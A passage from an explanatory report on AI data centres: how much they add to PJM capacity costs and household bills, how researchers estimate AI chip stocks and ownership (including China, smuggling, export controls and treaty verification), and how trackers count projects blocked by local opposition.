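Monitoring Analytics, the company that monitors PJM, estimates data centres' effect with a *counterfactual*, a calculation of what would have happened without them. It takes a past PJM auction, removes data centre demand from the forecast, and works out how much customers would have paid for capacity. For the July 2026 auction, it attributes $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion total to data centres. By that estimate, they raised the total by about 62%, from about $10.1 billion. Over the last four auctions, it attributes $29.4 billion to data centres, or 46% of the total.

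These shares are much larger than data centres' share of demand because the added demand raises the price of all the capacity PJM buys. Suppose a region buys 100 GW at $200 per megawatt-day, for a total of $20 million a day. Data centres then add 10 GW and the price rises to $300, which brings the total to $33 million a day. Data centres pay $3 million of this, and everyone else pays $30 million, up from $20 million.

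The monitor's method would attribute the whole $13 million increase to data centres, including the $3 million that data centres would pay. The $6.3 billion therefore overstates the extra cost to other customers if the data centres open as forecast. PJM wanted about 156,000 MW in total for 2028/29 (PJM, 2026), and forecast data centre demand is roughly a seventh of that. If data centres paid a seventh of the $16.4 billion, other customers would pay about $14.1 billion, which is $4 billion more than they would pay without the data centres.

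If developers build fewer data centres than PJM expects, other customers bear more of the $6.3 billion, because data centres that never open pay nothing. This risk is serious because many projects are speculative. Utility Dive reported that data centres accounted for $6.5 billion in the previous auction, held in December 2025, and that $6.2 billion of that was for sites not yet built.

Customers will not start paying for the July auction until June 2028. For current bills, the monitor's most recent estimate is that data centres added $10.48 per megawatt-hour to the wholesale cost of power from January to July 2026, or 9% of the total, according to Utility Dive. An average US household would pay an extra $111 a year, or about $9 a month, if suppliers passed the cost on evenly, but many will not. Power Magazine notes that the $16.4 billion is the capacity sold multiplied by the auction price.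 Some utilities own their plants or have separate contracts with generators, so the auction price does not affect all of their costs.

Data centres also do not explain most of the recent rise in wholesale costs, at least through capacity. The cost per megawatt-hour was $38.34 higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and the monitor attributes $11.11 of the 2026 cost to data centres. Energy prices contributed $23.47 of the increase. Energy prices averaged $155.39 in January and $47.76 in June, and demand from data centres changes too little between months to explain that swing on its own.

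The monitor's figure could be too low, because it covers only capacity costs. Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that data centres have also raised energy and transmission costs.

### Price caps and other causes

The price cap hides some of the effect of growing demand. Between the last two auctions, forecast data centre demand rose by 4,399 MW, yet the cost attributed to it fell from $6.5 billion to $6.3 billion. Extra demand cannot push up a price that is already at the cap, but it can add to a shortage. In July, PJM bought 6,831 MW less than it needed to meet its reliability standard.

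The high prices have other plausible causes besides data centres. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, blame the design of PJM's auctions and the way it models supply and demand. They rebuilt PJM's main planning model and estimate that its errors cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their employer, SemiAnalysis, sells access to its own model of the grid. Supply has also been slow to respond, with only 525 MW of new or upgraded capacity sold in the July auction. According to the State of New Jersey, investors are wary of building plants because they do not know how much data centre demand there will be or how PJM will change its rules.

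These explanations can all be correct. Prices rose because demand was high relative to supply, so removing data centres, correcting the model or building more plants could each have lowered them. The savings from these changes overlap, so researchers who add up the billions of dollars attributed to each cause can get a total larger than the actual increase. The monitor's $6.3 billion is a good estimate only of how much less the auction would have cost without data centres.

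Bowring wants PJM to make that separation in practice. Data centres would contract for their own generation or buy capacity in a separate auction under 15-year contracts, so other customers would not pay for capacity that data centres turned out not to need. In August, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, asked PJM to prevent excessive prices in the next auction (*Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030*, 2026). The office cited PJM's new process for vetting forecasts and the growing difficulty of getting local approval for data centres. By November, the monitor and advocates from several states wanted PJM to delay the auction planned for December until it had removed data centres from the forecast (Howland, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*, 2026).

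### Where growth held prices down

Studies of retail prices compare what customers paid in different states or regions. Rivera Rivota and colleagues reviewed evidence that, from 2019 to 2024, states where electricity demand grew faster generally had smaller price increases, and in some of them prices fell after adjusting for inflation. They explain that utilities were spending mainly on replacing old wires, which they would have done anyway, so higher sales spread that cost over more electricity. Brattle (2025), a consultancy that contributed to a Berkeley Lab study of prices, reports that the national average price had tracked inflation in recent years.

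Iowa fits this pattern. The data centres there that were included in the Harvard-led study of electricity use consumed the equivalent of 13.1% of the electricity sold in the state, according to Fortune, and Iowa's inflation-adjusted electricity prices fell between 2019 and 2025. This does not prove that data centres lowered prices, because companies that need a lot of electricity look for cheap power. Low prices may therefore attract growth as well as result from it.

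A state's average price can also fall without any household paying less. Suppose half of a state's electricity goes to households at 16 cents per kilowatt-hour and half to industry at 8 cents, for an average of 12 cents. If data centres then buy as much electricity as households do, at 8 cents, the average falls to 10.7 cents, but households still pay 16. Researchers therefore need to look at residential prices separately. Utility Dive (2026), citing Berkeley Lab data, reported that residential prices rose by 33% between 2019 and 2025, before adjusting for inflation, compared with 26% for commercial customers and 27% for industrial ones.

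Researchers who found little effect nationally still found price increases in PJM. Rhodium Group, a research firm, finds that demand growth is associated with lower prices across the country, but that proposed data centres have already raised prices in PJM. In an analysis for the Edison Electric Institute, a trade group for utilities, DeCourcey and Saraswat found that data centres had generally not raised retail rates, except in parts of PJM.

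Timing explains much of the apparent conflict. PJM's first very high capacity price took effect in June 2025, so price data for 2019 to 2024 don't reflect it. Grids also had room for more customers in those years, whereas capacity was scarce in PJM's recent auctions. A data centre can lower one part of a household's bill by helping to pay for existing lines, and raise another part by driving up the price of capacity.

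Data for 2025 are less reassuring. National average prices rose by 2.6% after inflation, and prices in Virginia and Texas increased after earlier declines. Berkeley Lab's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026), updated in July, covers 2025 and examines how the effects of growing demand vary, but it includes only the first seven months of the higher PJM prices.

### Oregon's growth

National averages can hide large local changes. In Oregon, data centres' share of electricity use rose from about 3% in 2015 to about 23% in 2025. According to Fortune, analysts at the consultancy ECOnorthwest and the University of Virginia estimated that data centres were associated with about 96% of the growth in the state's electricity sales between 2020 and 2025. Without data centres, sales would barely have grown, so utilities would have had little reason to expand the grid to serve higher demand.

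That makes it easier to identify who caused the cost of expansion, but not who paid it. Oregon households may have benefited if data centres used spare capacity and paid a fair share of the fixed costs. Households may have lost out if utilities bought expensive power or built new lines and spread the cost among all customers. A rise in bills would not show that data centres were responsible, because wildfire protection has also raised rates in western states.

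Oregon's other customers could also face much higher bills if data centres leave. If everyone paid the same fixed costs per unit of electricity, losing 23% of sales would raise those costs by about 30% for the remaining customers. The real increase would be smaller because data centres probably pay less per unit than households. Still, long contracts and exit fees are especially valuable in a state that depends heavily on one industry.

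### What would settle a particular case?

Federal statistics cannot show whether Oregon's data centres pay their share, because surveys of utilities usually classify customers only as residential, commercial, industrial or transport. In a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026), Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley asked the Energy Information Administration to require annual reports from data centres and other large users. Their list covers much of what an analyst would need to study a single site:

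- the rates the data centre pays, its upfront payments and its security deposit
- its electricity use by hour, over the year and at its peak
- the cost of any grid upgrades it made necessary, and how the utility divides that cost among customers.

An analyst would also need to know the contract's length, minimum charge and exit fee, and whether the site's power came from new plants or from existing ones that had been supplying other customers. The analyst could then compare everything the data centre will pay with the costs the utility would have avoided without it. Households benefit if the payments are larger and the regulator passes the difference on to them.

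The same data would help test a pledge that seven technology companies made at the White House in March 2026 to build, bring or buy the new generation their data centres need and to pay for grid upgrades. Bowring says they cannot fulfil the pledge in PJM under its current rules, because data centres and households buy capacity in the same auction. PJM has proposed a separate "backstop" auction to cover its capacity shortage, but acknowledges that the plan's success depends on states protecting their retail customers from having costs shifted onto them (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

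## How are AI chips counted, and what can governments do with the count?

Researchers can estimate how many AI chips exist without finding the data centres that hold them, because a handful of companies design nearly all of the chips and the largest report their revenue every quarter. Epoch AI estimates that the six designers it tracks had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, at least half of them that year. The estimates are most reliable for Nvidia and less reliable for Chinese designers, whose output matters a great deal for export controls and would matter for any agreement to limit AI development.

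### From design to data centre

| Step | What happens | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei or another company designs the chip | Specifications, launch dates, company accounts |
| Fabrication | TSMC in Taiwan, or SMIC for some Chinese chips, prints circuits on silicon wafers and cuts them into "dies" | Wafer prices, analysts' estimates of each customer's share |
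| Memory | Suppliers stack memory chips into high-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Reported prices per gigabyte, the memory listed for each chip |
| Packaging | TSMC or another firm joins dies and HBM in one unit | TSMC's packaging revenue, reports of how it divides its capacity |
| Server assembly | Dell, Supermicro and others build the chips into servers | Customs records, prices of complete servers |
| Installation | The owner puts the servers into a data centre and switches them on | Company statements, permits, satellite images |

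Nvidia records a sale when it delivers hardware to its immediate customer, often a server maker. The chips may not be in use until weeks or months later, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip owners. A count based on sales therefore includes sold chips still in a warehouse, but not Nvidia's unsold stock.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip components describes a separate dataset of the wafers, packaging and memory that leading designers used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. Supplier data are a useful check on chip counts because a designer cannot ship more chips than its suppliers can package. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging allocations to forecast that TSMC would make 1.1 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips that year. A year later, Amazon disclosed that it had just over 1.4 million. Epoch AI attributes about 300,000 of those to 2024, which leaves about 1.1 million for 2025,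 very close to the forecast.

### From revenue to chips

For Nvidia, the researchers start with revenue from "compute", which excludes most networking equipment. They estimate how much of it came from each type of chip, then divide by the price. Here is a simplified version for Nvidia's financial year from February 2024 to January 2025, when most sales were of the "Hopper" generation (the H100 and the similar H200):

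- Compute revenue: $102.3 billion
- Hardware only, without software and cloud services: $102.3 billion × 0.97 = $99.2 billion
- Hopper chips' share: $99.2 billion × 0.80 = $79.4 billion
- Number of chips: $79.4 billion ÷ $28,200 = **about 2.8 million**

Each of these chips counts as one H100-equivalent. The full model, which works quarter by quarter, gives about 2.7 million for 2024.

The price is the least certain number in the calculation. Nvidia does not publish one, and reports for 2024 range from $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some include the rest of the server. Epoch AI uses a range of $25,000 to $32,000, which would give between 2.5 million and 3.2 million chips. To combine such uncertainties, the researchers repeat their calculations many times with values drawn at random from each range.

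They could test the results when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave totals up to October 2025 for sales outside China:

| | Epoch AI's model | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper chips | 4.3 million | 4 million |
| Blackwell chips (the next generation) | 2.54 million | 3 million |
| Total in H100-equivalents, at 2.5 per Blackwell | 10.7 million | 11.5 million |

The model's estimate was 15% too low for Blackwell but only 7% too low for total computing capacity, because it was slightly too high for Hopper. Huang's slide listed 6 million Blackwell GPUs, but he was counting each die separately, and each Blackwell package contains two. Anyone who missed the small print would have doubled the number of chips.

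Other designers disclose less, or disclose different things:

| Chip | H100-equivalents | Estimated cost to the buyer | Main evidence for the number sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 2.5 | $33,000–42,000 | Nvidia's revenue, reported prices |
| Google TPU v7 | 2.3 | $12,000 | Revenue of Broadcom, Google's supplier |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.76 | No estimate | Outside analysts |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.66 | $4,000 | Amazon's disclosure |
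| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 0.26 | $8,500 | Cambricon's annual report |

Google does not publish the number of TPUs it buys, so Epoch AI estimates it by dividing Broadcom's revenue from TPUs by the price per chip. Broadcom, which arranges the chips' production, had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025, and roughly $12 billion of that probably came from Google's TPUs. Epoch AI estimates the price by adding up the cost of the silicon, memory and packaging, then allowing for Broadcom's profit. At a 60% margin, for example, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. One research firm puts the price of the newest TPU at $8,000 instead of $12,000, which would mean 50% more chips for the same spending.

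Estimates for Huawei differ far more. For 2025, the US Commerce Department estimated 200,000 Ascend chips, the research firm Bernstein 700,000 and SemiAnalysis 805,000. Epoch AI settled on 800,000, mainly because SemiAnalysis gave the most detail. It converts them to 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. That interval is too narrow, because the Commerce Department's figure would amount to only about 150,000 H100-equivalents even if all 200,000 chips were 910Cs. The department's figure may be lower because it counted only chips made entirely in China, whereas Huawei used to get many of its dies from TSMC, but nobody outside the department has confirmed this.

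### From sales to owners

Epoch AI combines three kinds of evidence to estimate how Nvidia's chips are divided among their owners. Nvidia says that large cloud companies provide about half of its data centre revenue, and financial analysts estimate each company's share of that revenue. Epoch AI then checks these shares against each company's capital spending. It raised Meta's share for 2025 from 11% to 13% because Meta's spending had grown so fast. Microsoft has the largest share, at 21%.

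Epoch AI estimates that Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate includes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Epoch AI says its ownership database counted some of Oracle's chips twice until April 2026, which inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%.

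OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing capacity they use, so a table of chip owners lists almost none of it under their names. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced a third database, which estimates how much capacity five leading developers use.

### Checking sales against sites

Amazon's chips gave an early test of how well counting chips at data centre sites can substitute for counting sales. At the end of 2025, two Amazon campuses in Indiana and Mississippi held an estimated 1.03 million Trainium2 chips between them. To estimate the worldwide total, Epoch AI had to guess what share of all Trainium2 chips those campuses held. It published its first total, 2.5 million, in January 2026, but Amazon disclosed a figure of 1.4 million a month later. The estimate for the two campuses could still be right, since they would then hold about three-quarters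 of the chips. The mistake was assuming that they held a much smaller share.

To estimate how much of the industry's computing capacity their database covers, the researchers add up the capacity of its sites and divide it by an estimate of all deployed capacity, which comes from chip sales. The share was about 15% in November 2025. It had reached 44% by September 2026, with 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On 3 December it was 46%, with 96 sites.

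So for every 100 H100-equivalents at listed sites, there are probably about 117 elsewhere. The estimate's 90% interval of 30% to 79% corresponds to a range of 27 to 233.

Much of the remainder is probably at the older and smaller sites that the database mostly leaves out. A small data centre of 20 MW could hold nearly 10,000 Blackwell chips, or 24,000 H100-equivalents, if it used about 2 kilowatts of IT power per chip, as the Abilene buildings do. Forty-six such sites would have as much computing power as Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world.

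Chip ownership also suggests where to look. Besides the five largest companies, Epoch AI lists dozens of smaller cloud providers, businesses that run their own chips, government-backed projects and national laboratories. CoreWeave, the largest of the smaller cloud providers, has 850 MW of active data centre capacity, spread over sites that are each less conspicuous than Colossus 2.

Some of the apparent gap may be chips that are not in any data centre. Companies sold over 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025, so if chips start operating three months after sale, at least 2.5 million were waiting for installation at the end of the year. That is an eighth of everything sold to date, and a small error in the assumed delay would noticeably change the coverage figure. The sales count also includes chips that have failed or that their owners have retired. But it omits chips from designers such as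 Intel, Cerebras and Microsoft, which Epoch AI thinks together account for less than 10% of the world's stock.

### Huawei's Horinger site

Companies in China disclose little, so researchers have to use the two kinds of count together. Cottier and Bye did this in their November 2026 study of Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The northern zone has few cooling towers, so they concluded that it probably does not hold powerful AI chips and left it out.

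Four complete buildings in the other two zones have enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power. Only 76% of the area's racks are reportedly in use, which lowers the estimate to about 217 MW, and excluding one building that has yet to open leaves 170 MW. The researchers inferred which chips were inside from what Huawei was selling four months before each building opened. They estimated 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

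They then compared this with Huawei's sales. The site would have taken about 11% of the 910C chips sold by March 2026, which is plausible for one of the largest AI data centres in China. This check is loose, though, because 5% or 20% would also have been plausible.

Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing capacity as Horinger but less than six times as much power. The difference comes from Horinger's Huawei chips, which provide about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with nearly 1,200 at Colossus 2. China's ability to build power plants quickly does not make up for its shortage of good chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei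 this year, but that the ratio will fall to 11 in 2028.

Cottier and Bye searched China's main data centre regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. One was Huawei's campus in Wuhu, but Epoch AI's revised estimate for Wuhu is only 53,000 H100-equivalents. DeepSeek may also build a cluster of 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), which relies on unnamed people familiar with the plan. Epoch AI's forecast for Horinger treats each of these chips as about half an H100, so DeepSeek's cluster would have roughly Horinger's current capacity.

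### How much computing does China have?

The fourteen-to-one ratio between Colossus 2 and Horinger overstates the national gap. Epoch AI's estimates imply a Chinese total of about 2 million H100-equivalents, of which Horinger would be only 4%. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a database built from customs and production records shows that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of about seven to one.

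ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a higher figure of 2.7 million, which includes Western cloud services that Chinese companies use from abroad. The next day, a second writer at ChinaTalk estimated how much capacity China's AI services would need and got 2.8 million. The agreement is not strong evidence, because the second writer already knew the first result and admits to a good deal of guesswork.

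Electrical capacity is a poor substitute for these counts. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Its own estimate, from a list of more than 1,000 facilities, is over 24 GW, compared with 56 GW in the United States. On these figures, China has over 40% of American capacity but only about a seventh of the AI computing. Most of the Chinese facilities presumably hold ordinary servers, and the AI chips in the rest are less efficient.

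Economists at the US Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's site and cluster data to chart computing capacity by country. They treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds and left China out of their chart of planned projects because too little is known about planned projects there.

### Smuggled chips

Since 2022, the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips and has refused most licences for China by default. Chinese buyers still get these chips through illicit dealers, resale in third countries and gaps in the rules, according to the *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) by C4ADS, a research group that investigates illicit trade.

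The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Epoch AI estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled in over all years up to the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The two estimates are compatible because Epoch AI's covers a longer period and gives newer chips more weight. If Epoch AI's median is right, about a third of China's AI computing capacity came from smuggled chips.

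Both estimates mainly extrapolate from cases that prosecutors or journalists have uncovered. This requires an assumption about how many shipments went undetected for each one that came to light, which no public data can establish. Uncertainty about that number is the main reason the top of Epoch AI's range is more than five times the bottom.

Customs records provide some independent evidence. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference were all H100 servers at about $35,000 per chip, it would represent around 91,000 chips, or 14% of the median estimate. Smugglers charge more than list prices, which would make the number smaller. Trade records also disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods that only pass through a port, so Epoch AI describes the gap as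 consistent with smuggling but not proof of it.

Smuggling estimates leave out a large legal route to computing power. A Chinese company can generally rent chips in a data centre outside China without importing them, as long as it is not on a sanctions list and follows rules on how it uses the chips.

### Where the chips are and who controls them

A government that wants its own AI capacity may want data centres on its territory, domestic companies to own them, or domestic companies to supply the chips. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Zoe Jay Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu at the University of Oxford (2025), distinguishes between these three. A country can have the first without the other two. If Microsoft builds a data centre in Sweden and fills it with Nvidia chips, Swedish courts and regulators have power over the building, but Microsoft decides who rents the chips, and the American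 government can restrict the sale of replacements.

Each meaning of sovereignty needs different data. Customs records and site databases show where chips are, while the ownership database shows which companies have them but not where they are. Under the third meaning, very few countries besides the United States and China have much sovereignty. Government-backed "sovereign AI" projects outside the United States made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, and Epoch AI notes that companies, not states, appear to own most of these projects.

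### Judging export controls

The most immediate use of chip counts in the American debate over export controls has been in arguments about the H200, which Nvidia received permission to sell to China in late 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) argues that three million H200s in one year would give China more computing power than its own factories could make until at least 2028. The numbers support the basic point, since three million H200s are three million H100-equivalents, which would more than double China's current total.

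The counts also show that the chip is not obsolete. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters mainly used H100-generation chips in December 2025. But companies may have been slower to reveal their newest clusters, so this finding may understate the use of newer chips.

Selling H200s to China could also leave fewer chips for American buyers. The licensing policy requires evidence that it will not, and Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* suggests testing this by converting chip counts into the components they require. Each H200 has 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, so three million would need 423 million gigabytes, worth roughly $4 billion to $8 billion. How much American buyers would lose depends on whether memory makers have spare capacity, so the test also needs data on their order books.

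Critics of the controls can find support in the same databases. After the United States banned sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed for China, demand for Chinese alternatives seems to have surged. Cambricon's sales of its main AI chip rose from about 25,000 in 2024 to 110,000 in 2025, and it reportedly aims for 500,000 in 2026. Epoch AI thinks the ban probably sped up this growth. But each chip counts as 0.26 H100-equivalents, so Cambricon's 2025 sales came to about 29,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Horinger's capacity. So far, the extra Chinese production has replaced a small part of what the controls keep out.

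None of these figures includes what China would have built without controls, or how much its developers achieve with the chips they have. To judge whether controls are slowing Chinese AI, an official would also need to know who is using the chips and for what. ChinaTalk argues that the US government cannot know this without requiring identity checks similar to those banks run on their customers.

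### Planning national capacity

The European Union plans to help pay for up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced processors, according to *From Chips to Grids* by the European technology think tank interface. With Nvidia's Blackwell chips, each gigafactory would have about 250,000 H100-equivalents and need roughly 200 MW of IT power. All five would have 1.25 million H100-equivalents, only slightly more than Colossus 2 has today. A minister who knew only the number of gigafactories might think they would bring the EU closer to parity with the United States than that.

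The number of processors is a poor target by itself. 
A target of 100,000 could be met with B200s, which would provide as much computing as 250,000 H100s, but a government could also meet it with 100,000 of the older H100s and get 60% less computing.

Electricity may limit the plan before chips do. European grid operators already treat a single connection above 50 to 100 MW as important to the whole power system, and new connections can take years. OpenAI paused a British data centre project in April 2026, citing high electricity costs and uncertain regulation. interface also doubts whether Europe has enough demand to justify the gigafactories. Chip counts cannot resolve that doubt, because they measure a country's capacity, not how much of it is idle. A planner would want usage figures from the smaller AI centres Europe has already funded.

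### Verifying an agreement to limit AI

If governments agreed to limit the computing capacity that anyone could use to train an AI model, each would want to know whether the others were complying. The Federation of American Scientists recommends satellite images as one way to check, and cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has a team that analyses images to verify that countries are not diverting nuclear material. Satellite images have a great advantage, because countries don't have to let inspectors in.

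| What a government would want to know | What images show | What inspection would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Has another country started a very large AI data centre? | Usually visible long before it opens | A visit to confirm what it is for |
| How many chips does a declared site have, and of what type? | A broad estimate, from power and cooling | A count of serial numbers, checked against the makers' records |
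| Are there chips at small, undeclared sites? | Very little | Records of where every chip went, and a right to visit suspicious buildings |
| Is a site training a model or answering users' requests? | Nothing | Records of the computing jobs, with a way to detect false ones |

Dispersed sites are the most serious gap. A country that wanted to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, somewhat more than Horinger has, would need 40,000 Blackwell chips and about 82 MW of IT power. A single site of that size would be fairly conspicuous. If the chips were divided among ten buildings, each would need about 8 MW, less than an ordinary data centre uses, and some of the buildings could be existing offices or warehouses. The federation's analyst doubts that images can reliably find even very large data centres if nobody knows where to look. However, dispersal makes it harder to train one model on all the chips,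 because chips in distant buildings exchange data more slowly.

A count based on sales would not catch this either. The 40,000 chips would cost around $1.5 billion, but Epoch AI's estimate of Blackwell sales was wrong by 460,000 chips, more than eleven times as many. Such totals are accurate enough for debating export policy but far too rough for finding one hidden cluster. Inspectors would need a ledger that tracks each chip by serial number from the factory through every resale, so that they could tell if one was missing. Smuggled chips already in China would be absent from the ledger or listed under the wrong owner, and negotiators would have to decide whether to offer amnesty to anyone who declares them.

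Even a complete ledger of chips would not show how they were used, because the same chips can train a model one week and serve customers the next. Power readings could help identify training, since a long run may keep thousands of chips busy at the same time, but an operator could disguise the pattern by running other work alongside it. Records of the jobs run on the chips would be better evidence but much more intrusive, since they could expose a company's methods or a military project. Governments would probably insist on a system that confirmed the size of a training run without revealing its contents.

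Production would be easier to monitor than use, at least for the chips that pass through TSMC, because inspectors could concentrate on a few factories and packaging lines. China's own production would be harder to monitor. Public estimates of Huawei's 2025 output range from 200,000 to 805,000 chips, so a country that agreed to a limit based on the lower figure could face four times as many chips as it expected.

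## What do the counts of blocked projects measure?

Data Center Watch publishes a widely quoted count of data centres that have faced local opposition. Its totals combine projects that developers have abandoned with projects that are still going ahead, usually behind schedule. The totals are good evidence that opposition has spread across the United States, but a poor measure of how much construction it has prevented.

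Data Center Watch's first report, which is free, covers projects from 2023 to early 2025 and lists $18 billion of them as blocked and $46 billion as delayed. Its later free summaries give only a combined figure for blocked and delayed projects. That figure was $98 billion for 20 projects in *Q2 2025 UPDATE* and about $130 billion for at least 75 projects in *Q1 2026*. It fell to $68 billion for 45 projects in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

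Data Center Watch also counts opposition groups, and found 142 for its first report. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the number rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later. The count for the following quarter was 843.

### Blocked, delayed and opposed

Data Center Watch's first report defines its terms:

- *Blocked*: the project has definitively stopped, because local authorities refused a permit or because the developer withdrew in response to local opposition.
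- *Delayed*: the original timetable has slipped, but the developer is still seeking approval. The cause may be a lawsuit, a longer review, a temporary refusal or opposition that forces a change of plan.
- *Opposition*: any effort to obstruct data centres or the infrastructure that supplies them with energy. This includes campaigns for stricter zoning, and for rules or taxes aimed at data centres.

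A few neighbours with an online petition count as one group, and so does a local chapter of the Sierra Club, a national environmental organisation. A group that campaigns against a new power plant can also count if it could indirectly hinder data centres. The number of groups is therefore a poor measure of how many people are involved. Signatures are also unevenly spread, with one petition against a project in Tennessee drawing more than 500,000 in the second quarter of 2026, over a third of the quarter's total.

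Some of the growth since the first report may come from a wider search. Data Center Watch originally looked for groups only in the 28 states where Amazon, Google, Meta or Microsoft had large projects in planning or development. But the *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* already covered groups in 42 states, and the count more than doubled in the next quarter with only seven more states covered. Wider coverage therefore explains little of that jump, although researchers may also have searched more thoroughly within each state.

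### The first sixteen projects

The first report is especially useful because it describes every project and gives most of their values. Six projects are blocked and ten are delayed. The values of the blocked projects add up to $17.8 billion, and one proposal accounts for $14 billion of that.

In May 2024, the developer Tract withdrew that proposal, which was for a site in Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona. Three months later it announced a similar project nearby, this time with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats a new proposal at a different site as a separate project, so it still counts the full $14 billion as blocked. The other five blocked projects total $3.8 billion.

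One of those five may be in the wrong category. DC Blox withdrew a $500 million proposal near Richmond, Virginia, in November 2024, then announced a smaller building on the same site in February 2025. Under Data Center Watch's definition, a project that its developer revives should count as delayed, but the report lists this one as blocked.

The delayed list includes projects that already had approval. Powhatan County, Virginia, postponed a decision on a $3 billion campus in July 2024 and approved the campus in October. Data Center Watch still counted it as delayed the following March, noting that it needed a new substation and power lines, which opponents might fight. In Santa Clara, California, the city council approved a data centre after a five-month delay. The report lists its value as $79 million, which is what the developer paid for the property.

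A withdrawn project can be counted as blocked or delayed depending on what its developer says it will do next. Provident Realty Advisors withdrew proposals in two neighbouring Indiana towns, Chesterton and Burns Harbor. Data Center Watch lists the Chesterton project as blocked and the Burns Harbor project as delayed, because Provident said it would modify the Burns Harbor plan. Five months later, Provident had not submitted a new plan.

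Two very large projects, Tract's proposal and the $24.7 billion Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia, make up 60% of the dollar total. Among the 13 projects with a value, the mean is about $5.0 billion but the median is $1.3 billion.

### Why the average project differs so much

Other trackers count different things. Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, counts projects that have stopped because of community opposition. It found 16, worth $64 billion, in the third quarter of 2026. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that local governments formally refused seven of them and ended four through zoning bans, and that developers withdrew the other five.

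More Than Just Parks' *Data Center Tracker* has a running total of 572 projects "stopped or paused", including any put on hold by a moratorium. Industrial Info Resources, which sells data on industrial projects, was tracking 112 cancelled or delayed data centres worth about $58 billion, according to Egan. The news outlet Heatmap runs a data service that counts projects cancelled after sustained local opposition. Its *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that about half of the $260 billion in cancellations came in the third quarter.

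| Tracker and period | What counts | Projects | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch, 2023 to March 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 16 | $64 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Data Center Watch, second quarter of 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 20 | $98 billion | $4.9 billion |
| Data Center Watch, first quarter of 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Data Center Watch, second quarter of 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion | $1.5 billion |
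| Relae, third quarter of 2026 | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Industrial Info, planned starts from 2025 to 2027 | Cancelled or delayed | 112 | $58 billion | $0.5 billion |
| More Than Just Parks, running total | Stopped or paused | 572 | Not given | – |

By coincidence, Relae's count for the quarter and Data Center Watch's first report both cover 16 projects with the same total value. All of Relae's projects stopped within three months, whereas Data Center Watch found that only six of its 16, worth $18 billion, were blocked in about two years.

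Missing values lower some of the averages. Heatmap finds that only about 60% of projects disclose the developer's planned investment. If that holds for Data Center Watch's 75 projects, the $130 billion covers only about 45 of them, and those would average $2.9 billion each. The fall in the average since 2025 could mean that opponents are taking on smaller projects, or that the tracker includes more projects without a published value.

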